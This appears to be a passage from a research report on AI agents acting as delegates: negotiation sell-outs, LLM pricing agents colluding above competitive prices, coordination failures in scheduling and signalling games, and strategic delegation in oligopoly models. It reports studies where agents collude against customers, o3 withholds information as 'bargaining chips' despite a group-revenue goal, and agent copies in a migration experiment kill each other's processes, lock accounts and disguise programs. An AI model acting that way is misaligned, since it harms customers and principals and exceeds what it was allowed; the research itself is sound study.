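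The failure was one of control on Tom's side, and it shows up in the individual alignment score, which compares a delegate's payoffs with its principal's. If the possible outcomes are no sale, a sale at £70 and a sale at £99, they are worth 0, 30 and 1 to Tom but 0, 1 and 1 to his assistant. The assistant scores about 0.51, while a faithful one would score 1. Calling the encounter cooperative hides the problem because the word describes how the two assistants got along. Better communication between them would only have helped Tom's assistant lose his money faster, so he needs a different assistant.

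A sell-out needs only one faulty delegate. Maya's assistant was right to ask for a high price. Suppose instead that both assistants are at fault. They agree on £70 but send the payment through a service that takes £10 from each side and pays a commission to the companies that run the assistants, although a free transfer was available. Maya and Tom each gain £20 instead of £30. This is collusion against both principals, and it is off their frontier because the free transfer would have been better for both. The sell-out at £99 is on the frontier, since Maya gains every pound that Tom loses.

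### Four tests for an agreement

Since the frontier can't separate a settlement from a sell-out, we need other tests. Four seem useful, though each has a weakness.

An agreement passes the *no-deal test* if each principal is better off with it than without it. The deal at £99 passes, because Tom gains £1. The test catches only the worst cases, but it is easy to apply, and it becomes stricter once we count the alternatives. If another shop sells an equally good desk for £65, Tom shouldn't pay Maya more than £65, whatever limit he gave his assistant. Even the deal at £70 leaves him £5 worse off than buying from the shop. An assistant whose only goal is to finish the negotiation has no reason to look for the other desk.

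The *loyal-delegate test* compares a delegate's result with what a faithful delegate of the same skill would have obtained from the same opponent. Bargaining rarely has one right answer, so the result has to be compared with a range. If Tom could rerun the negotiation a hundred times with a faithful assistant, and the price always fell between £60 and £80, then a price of £99 would be strong evidence that his own assistant had sold him out. A single price of £78 would show little, but a long series of purchases near the top of the range would be suspicious. The two delegates must be equally skilled because a bad price can also result from being outmatched. If Tom's assistant paid £95 and a faithful assistant of the same ability would have done so too, giving Tom's assistant the right goals would hardly have helped.

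The *endorsement test* is adapted from Clifton and colleagues, who ask whether principals would endorse the decisions that led to a conflict. The same question applies to agreements, but the answer depends on what the principals know. If Tom knows only that the price was within his limit, he may approve of £99. If he knows that Maya would have taken £40, he may regret paying even £70. A fairer question is whether he would have approved of what his assistant did, given what the assistant knew at the time. Even a lopsided deal can pass this version of the test. If Tom needed a desk by the evening and told his assistant not to haggle, £99 may be a faithful settlement.

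The *outsider test* asks whether the agreement harms anyone else. Almost every sale does, since somebody who hoped to buy the desk for £65 loses it to Tom. Only some of these harms make an agreement collusive, and we can't identify them from payoffs alone. Suppose Maya auctions the desk, and Tom and Priya both value it at £100. If they bid against each other, the price would reach about £100. Instead, their assistants agree that only Tom's will bid, in return for the same favour next week, and Tom gets the desk for £40. Maya receives about £60 less because the agreement deprives her of the competing bids an auction is supposed to provide.

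| Agreement | Better than no deal? | As good as a loyal delegate would get? | Would the principals endorse it? | Wrongs an outsider? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £70, both assistants faithful | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Settlement |
| £99, Tom's assistant only wants to finish | Yes, by £1 for Tom | Not for Tom | Not Tom | No | Sell-out |
| £99, Tom asked for speed at any price up to £100 | Yes | Yes, given what he asked for | Yes | No | Settlement |
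| £70 with a needless £20 in fees | Yes | No, for either | No | No | Collusion against both principals |
| Tom's and Priya's assistants don't bid against each other | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, Maya | Collusion against the seller |

The categories can overlap. If Maya's assistant had paid Tom's to accept £99, the deal would have been a sell-out and collusion at once.

### Why disputes usually leave something to save

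In a constant-sum game, such as two heirs dividing £100, delegates cannot benefit both principals by cooperating. If they cooperate, they either change nothing or help one heir at the other's expense, so their cooperation is a reason to check what they did.

Few disputes stay constant-sum once we count the cost of fighting them. *Disputing Through Agents*, a 1994 law review article by Gilson and Mnookin, describes two people, Able and Baker, who disagree about how to divide $100. Each has some evidence that the other lacks, and they simultaneously choose whether to disclose all of it or hide the unfavourable part. If one side hides evidence, the other must spend $15 to uncover some of it. A judge then divides the money.

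| Able | Baker | Able receives | Baker receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discloses | Discloses | $50 | $50 | $100 |
| Hides | Discloses | $70 | $15 | $85 |
| Discloses | Hides | $15 | $70 | $85 |
| Hides | Hides | $35 | $35 | $70 |

Able gets more by hiding, whether Baker discloses ($70 rather than $50) or hides ($35 rather than $15), and the same is true of Baker. Both therefore hide, and together they get $30 less than if both had disclosed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the exchange in which neither assistant delivered.

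If uncovering evidence were free, the total would always be $100. If both sides hid evidence, each would get $50. If only one did, it would get $70 and the other $30. Each would still have a reason to hide evidence, but hiding it would waste nothing, so no agreement could make both better off. The $15 cost gives Able and Baker a shared interest in settling. Legal fees and delay have the same effect in most real disputes. Risk can also have this effect. If both heirs would rather have £50 for certain than an even chance of £100 or nothing, both gain by settling even when going to court is free.

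### Lawyers as delegates

Two litigants who will probably never face each other in court again have little reason to build a reputation for honesty. Their lawyers have a reason to, because they handle one case after another. Gilson and Mnookin argue that a client can make a believable promise to cooperate by hiring a lawyer who is known for cooperating and would lose a valuable reputation by hiding evidence.

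In their model, the clients reveal their choice of lawyer before the case begins. A client who has chosen a cooperative lawyer can switch if the other side has chosen an aggressive one. This makes the cooperative choice safe for Able. If Baker also chooses a cooperative lawyer, Able gets $50. If Able had chosen an aggressive lawyer instead, Baker would have switched and Able would have got $35. If Baker starts with an aggressive lawyer, Able switches and gets $35, the same as if Able had chosen an aggressive lawyer from the start.

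Croson and Mnookin (1997), in *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation?*, tested this idea in a laboratory. Participants chose an agent to play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for them. One agent always cooperated, another never did, and a third played a mix of moves that the participant set in advance. Two cooperative agents earned their principals $5 each, and two uncooperative ones earned $3 each. When a cooperative agent faced an uncooperative one, its principal got $1 and the other got $7. In one version, choices were final. In the other, participants who had picked the cooperative agent could change their minds if the other participant had not picked it too. Participants chose the cooperative agent significantly more often when they had this option.

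The result supports the part of the theory about clients, but it can't show that real lawyers resist the temptation to cheat, because the experiment fixed how each agent would behave, which made the agents more like software than lawyers. An AI delegate could do the cooperative lawyer's job if the other side could reliably find out how it behaves.

The example also shows that the loyal-delegate test has to include how the other side would have responded to a different kind of delegate. Once both lawyers are disclosing evidence, Able's lawyer could win $70 instead of $50 by hiding some, so a test that ignored Baker's response would count the honest lawyer as disloyal to Able. But Baker would not have kept a cooperative lawyer against an opponent known to hide evidence, and Able would have ended up with $35.

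Delegation to lawyers can also make a dispute worse, and Gilson and Mnookin warn that lawyers may collude to prolong a fight that benefits them. Suppose we change their example slightly, so that the $15 each client spends on uncovering evidence goes to that client's own lawyer. Each lawyer then earns $15 if the opposing lawyer hides evidence and nothing if the opposing lawyer discloses it. The lawyers do best when both hide evidence, but the clients then get $35 each instead of $50. The lawyers appear to be bitter opponents in court, while each is earning the other a fee at the clients' expense. An observer who looked only at how the delegates treated each other would mistake this collusion for conflict, which is the opposite of the mistake about Tom's desk.

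The other danger is that a client with a lot at stake may persuade a cooperative lawyer to cheat just this once. A law firm might protect its reputation better than a single lawyer could, but the firm's interests can differ from those of its lawyers. Gilson and Mnookin describe cooperation among some leading family lawyers in California, while many people think commercial litigators have become more aggressive. Gilson and Mnookin suggest that the size of the legal market, the lawyers' incentives, the complexity of the work and the local legal culture explain such differences. This gives reason to expect cooperation among AI delegates to vary too, depending on who pays for them and how often the same ones meet.

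### Pricing agents and their customers

Lawsuits mostly concern the clients and their lawyers, but when firms delegate their pricing, the customers who pay higher prices because the delegates cooperate may have no delegate of their own.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, gave each of two competing firms a pricing agent running on GPT-4. They told each agent to maximise its own firm's long-run profit and said nothing about colluding. The agents saw past prices and their own firm's sales and profits, but they couldn't send each other messages. In 42 runs of 300 rounds each, the agents generally settled on prices above the competitive level, defined as the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

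When the instructions simply stressed profit, the firms' combined profit came close to what a single owner of both could earn. Adding that a lower price usually sells more brought prices down, though they stayed above the competitive level. To find out why, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then raised its price by about 5% of the markup that a monopolist would charge. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered the price by about the same amount.

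They repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. The agents still charged 1.79 on average, which was closer to the monopoly price of 1.92 than to the competitive price of 1.47.

Firms in real markets are unlikely to all use the same model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four firms in a similar market and gave them small, cheap models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek. He ran each of eleven combinations 20 times, for 200 rounds per run. The table shows some of the combinations. The profit index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. The customer index measures how much customers gain from buying, from 0 at the monopoly price to 1 at the competitive price.

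| Market | Average price | Profit index | Customer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Four Claude agents | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini agents | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek agents | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT agents | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

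The Claude agents are the clearest case of collusion. They followed their instructions and earned their firms most of the available extra profit. We would call this successful cooperation if we counted only the firms as parties and not their customers.

Adding the customers doesn't turn the high price into conflict, however. If all four firms charge the same price, raising it from 1.33 towards 2.05 helps them and hurts their customers. Every price in that range is on the frontier of firms and customers together, unless the customers can pay the firms to charge less. Above 2.05 the firms lose too, because too many customers stop buying, and a lower price would help everybody. Prices rose above 2.05 in 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT agents, drifting to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in four runs with Gemini agents, where they froze at the opening price of 3.00. In their notes, those Gemini agents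 described the result as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but each firm was earning less than half the competitive profit, so the description was not evidence that anyone benefited.

The endorsement test gives a mixed result for the firms. A merchant who cares only about profit would probably approve of the Claude agents, but one who also wants to stay within the law might not. Fish and colleagues point out that several merchants could adopt such agents in good faith and still end up with collusive prices. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no. An agent can therefore faithfully pursue its firm's goal and still do something the firm would reject.

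Lee also found that the firms whose agents keep prices high don't gain the most from those prices. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, the Gemini agents charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek agents 1.79. That small difference gave the firms with DeepSeek agents a profit index of 0.87, against 0.59 for the firms with Gemini agents. Across all the markets, when a competitor undercut a Gemini agent after the first 30 rounds, the agent lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time.

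The loyal-delegate test suggests that the Gemini agents didn't sell out their firms, although it looks as if they did. If those two firms had also used DeepSeek agents, all four agents in the market would have been DeepSeek, and the profit index in that market was only 0.24. Their patient Gemini agents earned them more than that, and earned their competitors even more. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it changes two firms' agents at once and Lee didn't test a Gemini agent with a better strategy. His results also varied a great deal between runs of the same market, and none of the seven effects of mixing models remained significant under his main test after he corrected for multiple comparisons. He used one set of instructions and each company's cheapest model, so the ranking of models may not last.

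Hammond and colleagues describe some evidence from outside the laboratory. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017, and profit margins rose by 28% in areas with two competing stations. Lee notes that margins in these areas rose only after both stations had adopted the software. This is what one would expect if the increase came from how the programs responded to each other. The software was older than today's language models, but the customers' position was the same.

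Two further studies looked at firms that choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language-model agents divided up a market with several products without being told to. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of preventing this in the same kind of market, with 90 runs for each. Without safeguards, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. Adding a written ban on collusion to the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it. A separate program that checked public market results for signs of coordination and applied penalties from a published list reduced the rate to 5.6%.

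A penalty changes the agents' payoffs, whereas a ban in their instructions leaves collusion as profitable as before. This makes sense if the agents collude because they faithfully pursue their firms' profits. But the program had access to the results of a simple simulated market, and real regulators have much less information.

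## When delegates fail to coordinate and their principals agree

Sometimes two people want the same thing, but the assistants acting for them fail to arrange it. This is the opposite of what happens when pricing agents cooperate at their customers' expense.

Maya and Tom are now colleagues and need an hour together on Thursday. Both are free at 10:00 and 15:00. Each values a 10:00 meeting at 10, a 15:00 meeting at 6 and no meeting at 0, so they have a common interest in the strict sense. Each leaves the booking to an assistant. Other people take both slots before the assistants book anything, so Maya and Tom each get 0 instead of 10. This is miscoordination between Maya and Tom, but their calendars don't show what went wrong between the assistants.

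One possibility is a *blind guess*, in which both assistants are faithful but have to book at the same moment without exchanging messages. Maya's assistant books 10:00, Tom's books 15:00, and the calendar system cancels both because the times don't match.

The assistants may instead have had a *stale haggle*. Maya used to teach in the mornings, and her assistant still values 10:00 at 3 and 15:00 at 8. Tom used to have a regular afternoon call, and his assistant still values 10:00 at 8 and 15:00 at 3. For two days, each assistant argues for the slot it values more.

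The last possibility is a *contest*. The assistants know exactly what Maya and Tom want, but each has been told to win the best slot for its own user and treats any concession as a defeat. When Maya's assistant proposes 10:00, Tom's assistant demands that Maya take the notes in return. Maya's assistant refuses and demands that Tom take them, even though neither Maya nor Tom minds taking notes.

| | 10:00 | 15:00 | No meeting | What the empty calendar is |
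|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, Tom | 10, 10 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | Miscoordination |
| Assistants in the blind guess | 10, 10 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | Miscoordination |
| Assistants in the stale haggle | 3, 8 | 8, 3 | 0, 0 | Conflict |
| Assistants in the contest | 1 for the winner, −1 for the loser | The same | 0, 0 | A draw |

In the stale haggle, the assistants ended up with no meeting, though either meeting would have been better for both of them, so the outcome was off their own Pareto frontier. The contest, by contrast, is constant-sum, so by the definitions used so far nothing went wrong between the assistants.

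### How faithful assistants miss each other

A faithful assistant may book 15:00 if it doubts that the other assistant will book 10:00. Suppose Tom's assistant thinks Maya's will book 10:00 with probability p and 15:00 otherwise. Booking 10:00 then has an expected value of 10p, and booking 15:00 has an expected value of 6(1 − p). These are equal at p = 3/8, so Tom's assistant should book 15:00 only if it thinks the chance that Maya's will book 10:00 is below 37.5%.

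Tom's assistant might expect a 15:00 meeting if every assistant it has dealt with puts project meetings in the afternoon. Both assistants booking 15:00 is an equilibrium, as is both booking 10:00. Either habit is therefore stable among assistants that share it. The company that built Tom's assistant may have tested it only with copies of itself, which all met at 15:00, so nobody noticed a problem. Maya's assistant comes from a company whose copies all meet at 10:00. Each assistant's choice is a best response to the partners it knows. When a game has several equilibria, each player must work out which one the others are playing, a problem game theorists call *equilibrium selection*.

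The GPT-3.5 drivers, one trained on American driving rules and the other on Indian ones, were in the same position when they blocked an ambulance. Hammond and colleagues had each driver choose a simple move, such as changing to the right lane, without consulting the other.

Newer models still have trouble with conventions, at least in small games. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, studied agents that must coordinate without any prior arrangement. In one game, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or off for free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal himself. A right guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one costs them 10. (Either player can also end the game for a small sum.)

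Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5. If Bob guesses from the light, signalling does better on average only if the chance that both read the light the same way is above 75%. Without a convention, that chance is about 50%, so the signal is worth nothing on average.

Most of the frontier models signalled anyway. In one episode Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, used "on" for the cat because a cat seemed like the first option, though it had noted in its reasoning that there was no inherent reason to prefer one meaning. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided that the natural meaning of "on" was a dog. Gemini could coordinate with itself, but pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5.

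Another of their games is closer to the choice between 10:00 and 15:00. One lever pays slightly more than the others (1.01), and a different lever is marked with a big red arrow. Two agents will choose the same lever if both go by payoff or both go by the arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs that chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. A single best outcome therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will both choose it, although the payoff gap in this game was much smaller than the gap between 10 and 6.

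More capable models don't reliably do better. More reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. A small open model, Qwen3-14B, found the best strategy when much larger ones did not. Telling the agents that their partner was an identical copy also made results worse. GPT-5.2's rate of removing the wall fell from about 75% to about 5%, apparently because it relied on the copies sharing an idea of what is natural, which they didn't.

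A short shared text telling agents to avoid any convention that could be swapped for an equivalent one helped. With it, the agents consistently removed the wall, and failures fell in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine for GPT-5.2. The text also made agents too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention gradually. For Maya and Tom, the equivalent of removing the wall might be an assistant that asks them both which slot to book. If the interruption lowers each person's payoff by 1, asking is worth 9, and guessing 10:00 is better only if the other assistant is more than 90% likely to guess it too.

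Hayler and colleagues didn't let the agents talk, but most scheduling assistants can. A single message proposing 10:00 would have prevented the blind guess. However, *CooperBench*, a 2026 study of AI agents that write software together, found that communication alone didn't improve their coordination. The agents left out key information, broke their commitments and misjudged what their partners were doing.

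### Old preferences and unspoken reasons

In the stale haggle the assistants talked for two days. Maya's assistant ranks her two slots in the wrong order. Tom's ranks the slots correctly for him but undervalues 15:00, so it holds out too readily. Offered 15:00, it will hold out for 10:00 if it sees more than a 3/8 chance of getting it, whereas Tom would want a chance above 6/10. On the individual alignment measure that Sourbut and colleagues used in their simulations, Maya's assistant scores about 0.49 and Tom's about 0.87.

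Correcting only Maya's assistant would end the dispute, because both assistants would then want 10:00. Correcting only Tom's would make it more willing to compromise, but they would still disagree about the time.

An assistant's information about its user can be wrong from the start, for instance if it comes from a short interview, or it can go out of date. The mistake often goes uncorrected in a negotiation because the assistants don't explain their reasons. If Maya's assistant had explained that she teaches in the mornings, Tom's assistant might have found her message saying that the course was over. But an assistant that is protecting its user's privacy or its own bargaining position will just say that 15:00 is better.

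*CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of this situation. Five assistants each managed a separate private calendar with 16 slots. They had to arrange five meetings one after another, each for three of the five users, by exchanging messages and then writing the meeting into their own calendars. A meeting counted only if all three assistants wrote it into the same slot and doing so didn't undo an earlier meeting. Many slots already held errands, which the assistants could move at some disruption to their users. The users' interests differed slightly, since somebody had to move an errand, but all the assistants were supposed to keep the disruption low.

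Across seven models, the assistants booked between 77% and 93% of their meetings. Models that sent more messages did not reliably find lower-cost arrangements. In a simple program used for comparison, every assistant sent the cost of each slot to the meeting's organiser, who picked the lowest-cost one. This program booked every meeting and used fewer messages than any of the language models. Another program, which revealed nothing about its users' calendars, booked fewer than half.

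Sharing too little information can make coordination worse. GPT-5.4 Mini gave away little about its users' calendars, but when errands differed in importance it also incurred the most avoidable cost and shared the burden least evenly. It offered slots about as often as the other models, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of the messages that Zou and colleagues audited, against 29.2% for the others. The assistants were forbidden to share exact costs but could describe a slot as hard to free, so an assistant could have said more without breaking the rules. *CalBench* assumes that the assistants report truthfully. An assistant that exaggerated how busy its user was would add deception, as with the bluffing seller, to the problem of sharing too little.

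### One instruction, two opposed goals

In the contest, both assistants get the same instruction, "Win the best slot for your user." Their goals are symmetric but not identical, because "your user" refers to a different person for each assistant. The instruction "Find the slot that suits Maya and Tom best" would have given both the same goal.

A mild taste for winning would do little harm. Suppose each assistant values the meeting at 10, as its user does, gains an extra w if the other side takes the notes, and loses w if its own side does. If both give way, they toss a coin, which is worth 10 on average. Let q be the probability that the other assistant gives way. Then:

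- holding out is worth (10 + w)q;
- giving way is worth 10q + (10 − w)(1 − q).

These are equal when q = 1 − w/10. If both assistants behave alike, the probability that both hold out and lose the meeting is (w/10)². That is 1% when winning is worth 1 and 25% when it is worth 5. When it is worth 10, neither ever gives way. A developer who gives an assistant a small reward for good terms may see no failures for a long time, then many after increasing the reward.

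The rivalry can also appear without any instruction to compete. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) put ten copies of a model in a 20-round game. Each copy had tasks that needed information held by the others. Agents could send information without penalty and keep their own copy of it. Every agent was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that asked for everything it needed and sent everything it was asked for completed 204 tasks.

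Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the program's total, OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and its more capable o3 only 17%. In many of its private notes, o3 treated the information as something to trade, and in one it called a piece "a great bargaining chip". About 39% of o3's notes explicitly mentioned withholding or leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's did.

Small changes to the incentives had large effects on some models. A bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece sent nearly tripled o3's output. Hiding the other agents' revenue improved GPT-5-mini's performance by about half, which suggests that seeing it had encouraged the model to compete, but it made Claude Sonnet 4 perform worse. The ranking is already old because all eight models date from 2025.

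Delegates whose principals agree can fail to coordinate even when they communicate clearly. In an investment game in *CollabSim* (2026), agents could take a guaranteed individual return or pay into a group pot. In one failed run, they discussed the choice and understood each other, but all kept to their individual investments. In another game, a group failed because no agent formed a plan for the whole group.

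### Groups of Claude agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) covers both kinds of problem. It doesn't sort its experiments by principal, so this report sorts them by the instructions the agents received.

Three of the experiments amount to one principal with many agents. In the first, 45 agents with identical instructions and a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266, while agents working independently found 21 with about a quarter of the computation. But the two groups didn't search all the same code, and within the parts assigned to the independent agents, both methods used about the same amount of computation per flaw. This was an easy case for coordination, because one agent's missed flaw didn't spoil another agent's work.

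Building a text-based fantasy game was harder, since each part depended on the others. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours, and all the games were bad. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code and merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because their agents kept to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared a lot of code and still merged most of its changes. Assigning roles, or appointing one agent as chief executive, made little difference.

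In the third experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong one, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, which together pointed to the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents had the same goal and could talk freely, but groups failed because agents either didn't share the decisive facts or gave them less weight than the apparent consensus.

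Similarity between the agents caused some of the trouble. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a branch of the code with the same name. Copies of one model have an advantage when two assistants must make the same choice, such as meeting at 10:00, but sharing out names, files or meeting rooms requires different choices.

The agents in the pricing experiment clearly had separate principals, at least in the story. Each of the three to eight agents maximised its own firm's profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public board. The agents coordinated successfully in both cases, through the kind of collusion already seen in other pricing agents.

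The migration experiment is the hardest to classify. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. With every model, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They killed each other's processes, locked each other's accounts and disguised their own programs. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. Agents running on a Mythos model sometimes locked the others out before negotiating.

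The agents' goals were incompatible because the server would end up in one language, but their users' interests may not have clashed. Three departments that each need a different language have a real dispute, whereas three managers at one company who gave contradictory orders by accident might all be happy with any version that works. In the managers' case, the turf war would be the same kind of failure as Maya and Tom's empty calendar, except that the agents used malware.

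### Telling the histories apart

One missed meeting is compatible with all three explanations. A few checks would separate them.

| Check | Blind guess | Stale haggle | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the assistants' messages | There are none | Each argues for a different time | Each wants a concession, whatever the time |
| Ask Maya and Tom what they want and compare | The assistants have it right | They have it wrong | They have it right |
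| Offer each assistant 10:00 with no conditions | Both accept | Tom's accepts, Maya's asks for 15:00 | Both ask for more |
| Let one assistant propose a time first | Solves it | May only start the argument | Starts the contest |
| Correct the stored preferences | Changes nothing | Solves it | Changes nothing |

The unconditional offer is the most informative check because it gives an assistant what its user wants most. An assistant that turns it down either misunderstands what its user wants or has a goal of its own. We can tell which by comparing the assistant's view of what its user wants with what Maya and Tom say.

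Yadav and colleagues did something similar by automating one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the best possible result, so it could do the task. When a program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. The shortfall came from o3 not sending the information, so better instructions about how to ask would not have addressed the problem. The same method would work on a scheduling assistant. A tester could replace its partner with a program that accepts anything, then with one that makes fair proposals, and see which change gets the meeting booked.

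The messages are weaker evidence because, as Yadav and colleagues warn, a model's written reasoning may justify a choice after the fact. GPT-5.2's confident explanation of what "on" means, for example, made an arbitrary choice sound reasonable. A preference may also come from a model's training, where testers can't look it up and have to infer it from many choices. A failure can also have several causes. An assistant that has an out-of-date preference and also tries to win would fail two of the checks, and correcting the preference would help only a little.

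The migration experiment doesn't show what the three users would have accepted, because the agents' logs record only the instructions they were given. In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents cleaned up their code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to intervene.

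## When principals give delegates goals that differ from their own

In *strategic delegation*, a principal deliberately gives a delegate a goal different from the principal's own to change how others behave. In the earlier cases, by contrast, a difference in goals meant that something had gone wrong. A strategic delegate isn't faithful in the strict sense, but it may earn its principal more than a faithful one would.

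### Two cider makers

Maya and Tom now each make cider and sell it in the same town. Each has an AI agent that decides how many crates to bring to market. A crate costs £30 to make and sells for £60 minus £1 for every crate the two agents bring in total. If Maya's agent brings q₁ crates and Tom's brings q₂, Maya's profit is (30 − q₁ − q₂)q₁.

Suppose both agents are faithful. Maya's profit is highest when q₁ = (30 − q₂)/2, so her agent brings fewer crates when it expects more from Tom's. When both bring 10, each agent is playing a best response to the other. The price is then £40 and each owner earns £100. If the owners had agreed to bring 7.5 crates each, both would have earned £112.50.

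Now Maya tells her agent that a crate costs £30 − s₁, and Tom tells his that it costs £30 − s₂. The agents know each other's instructions and act on the false costs. Solving their two best responses together gives

q₁ = (30 + 2s₁ − s₂)/3 and q₂ = (30 + 2s₂ − s₁)/3.

The real margin on each crate is m = (30 − s₁ − s₂)/3. Each £1 that Maya takes off the stated cost raises her output by two thirds of a crate and lowers the margin by a third of a pound. Understating the cost is profitable because Tom's agent expects more cider from hers and so brings a third of a crate less.

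Maya's profit is m × q₁, which stops rising when (2/3)m − (1/3)q₁ = 0. Putting in the formulas for m and q₁ turns this first-order condition into

s₁ = (30 − s₂)/4.

If Tom gives his agent the true cost, Maya earns the most by choosing s₁ = 7.5. Her agent brings 15 crates and Tom's brings 7.5, so she earns £112.50 and he earns £56.25. But Tom can do the same calculation. Each owner's choice is best given the other's when s₁ = s₂ = 6, so both agents act as if a crate cost £24. Each brings 12 crates, the price falls to £36, and each owner earns £72.

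| Maya states | Tom states | Maya earns | Tom earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | £30 | £100 | £100 |
| £24 | £30 | £112 | £64 |
| £30 | £24 | £64 | £112 |
| £24 | £24 | £72 | £72 |

Maya and Tom each earn more by stating £24, whatever the other does. Their choice of instructions is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and each earns £28 less than if both had stated their true costs. Their customers gain because they get 24 crates at £36 instead of 20 at £40.

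John Vickers published a model of this kind in 1985. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) has a version in which owners pay managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. A manager whose pay puts weight α on profit and 1 − α on revenue behaves as if the unit cost c were αc, so stating a cost of £24 instead of £30 has the same effect as setting α to 0.8. If costs are low enough compared with what customers will pay, owners choose a negative α, which penalises profit. A monopolist has no reason to distort its manager's goal, and in Fershtman and Judd's model the distortion also vanishes as the number of firms grows. The distortion matters when there are only a few parties and each can affect what the others do.

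Maya's agent has a different goal from Maya. Its individual alignment is about 0.74 over the four outcomes in which each agent brings 10 or 12 crates. Treating the difference as a fault and restoring the true costs would raise each owner's profit to £100, but each owner would then gain £12 by putting the false cost back.

We have to judge the loyalty of Maya's agent by the instruction she chose, including its effect on Tom's agent. Bringing 12 crates may still look disloyal, because if Tom's agent brings 12, Maya would earn £81 with 9 crates instead of £72 with 12. But an agent known to reason that way would be a faithful one, and Tom's agent would have brought 14 crates against it, leaving Maya with £64.

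A delegate can also share its principal's preferences and still be disloyal. *Loyal Agents* (2026) defines loyalty as controlling information so that the delegate protects its principal's strategic interests while exchanging what the task requires. An assistant that ranks every outcome exactly as Tom does would be disloyal in this sense if it told a seller the most he would pay.

### Competing on price

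The result reverses when firms choose prices and sell products that are similar but not identical. Suppose Maya makes dry cider and Tom makes sweet. A crate now costs £10 to make, and Maya sells 43 − 2p₁ + p₂ crates when she charges p₁ and Tom charges p₂. Tom's sales follow the same rule with the prices swapped.

Each faithful agent charges £21 a crate, sells 22 crates and earns its owner £242. In the equilibrium of Fershtman and Judd's model, each owner tells its agent that a crate costs £11.50, which is more than the true cost. Each agent then charges £22, sells 21 crates and earns its owner £252. If the owners had acted jointly, they could have charged £26.50 and earned £272.25 each, so the false costs give them about a third of the extra profit they could have made together.

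The difference comes from how the rival responds. An agent that expects its rival to bring more cider brings less itself, so looking aggressive is profitable. An agent that expects its rival to charge more raises its own price, so looking relaxed is profitable. If only Maya overstates her cost, she earns about £243 and Tom about £251, so Tom gets most of the benefit. Lee found a similar imbalance between firms whose pricing agents kept prices up and those whose agents charged slightly less.

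The owners in this market made no agreement, and each changed only their own agent's instructions, but customers still pay £1 more per crate. Fershtman and Judd assume that owners don't reward managers for a rival's profit, partly because that might be illegal as a device for collusion. The overstated costs have a milder version of the effect such rewards would have, even though the instructions don't mention the rival.

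### What the other side has to know

All of this depends on each agent knowing the other's instructions. Suppose Maya and Tom are back in the market where they choose quantities, and Tom's agent expects Maya's to bring 10 crates. Maya secretly tells her agent that her cost is £24, so it brings 13. Tom's agent doesn't know about the instruction and still brings 10, and Maya earns £91 instead of £100.

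The outcome in which both owners understate their costs also isn't stable when instructions are secret. If Tom's agent expects Maya's agent to bring 12 crates and brings 12 itself, Maya gains by secretly giving her agent the true cost again, since it then brings 9 crates and earns her £81. The only outputs that neither owner would secretly change are 10 and 10, the same as without strategic delegation.

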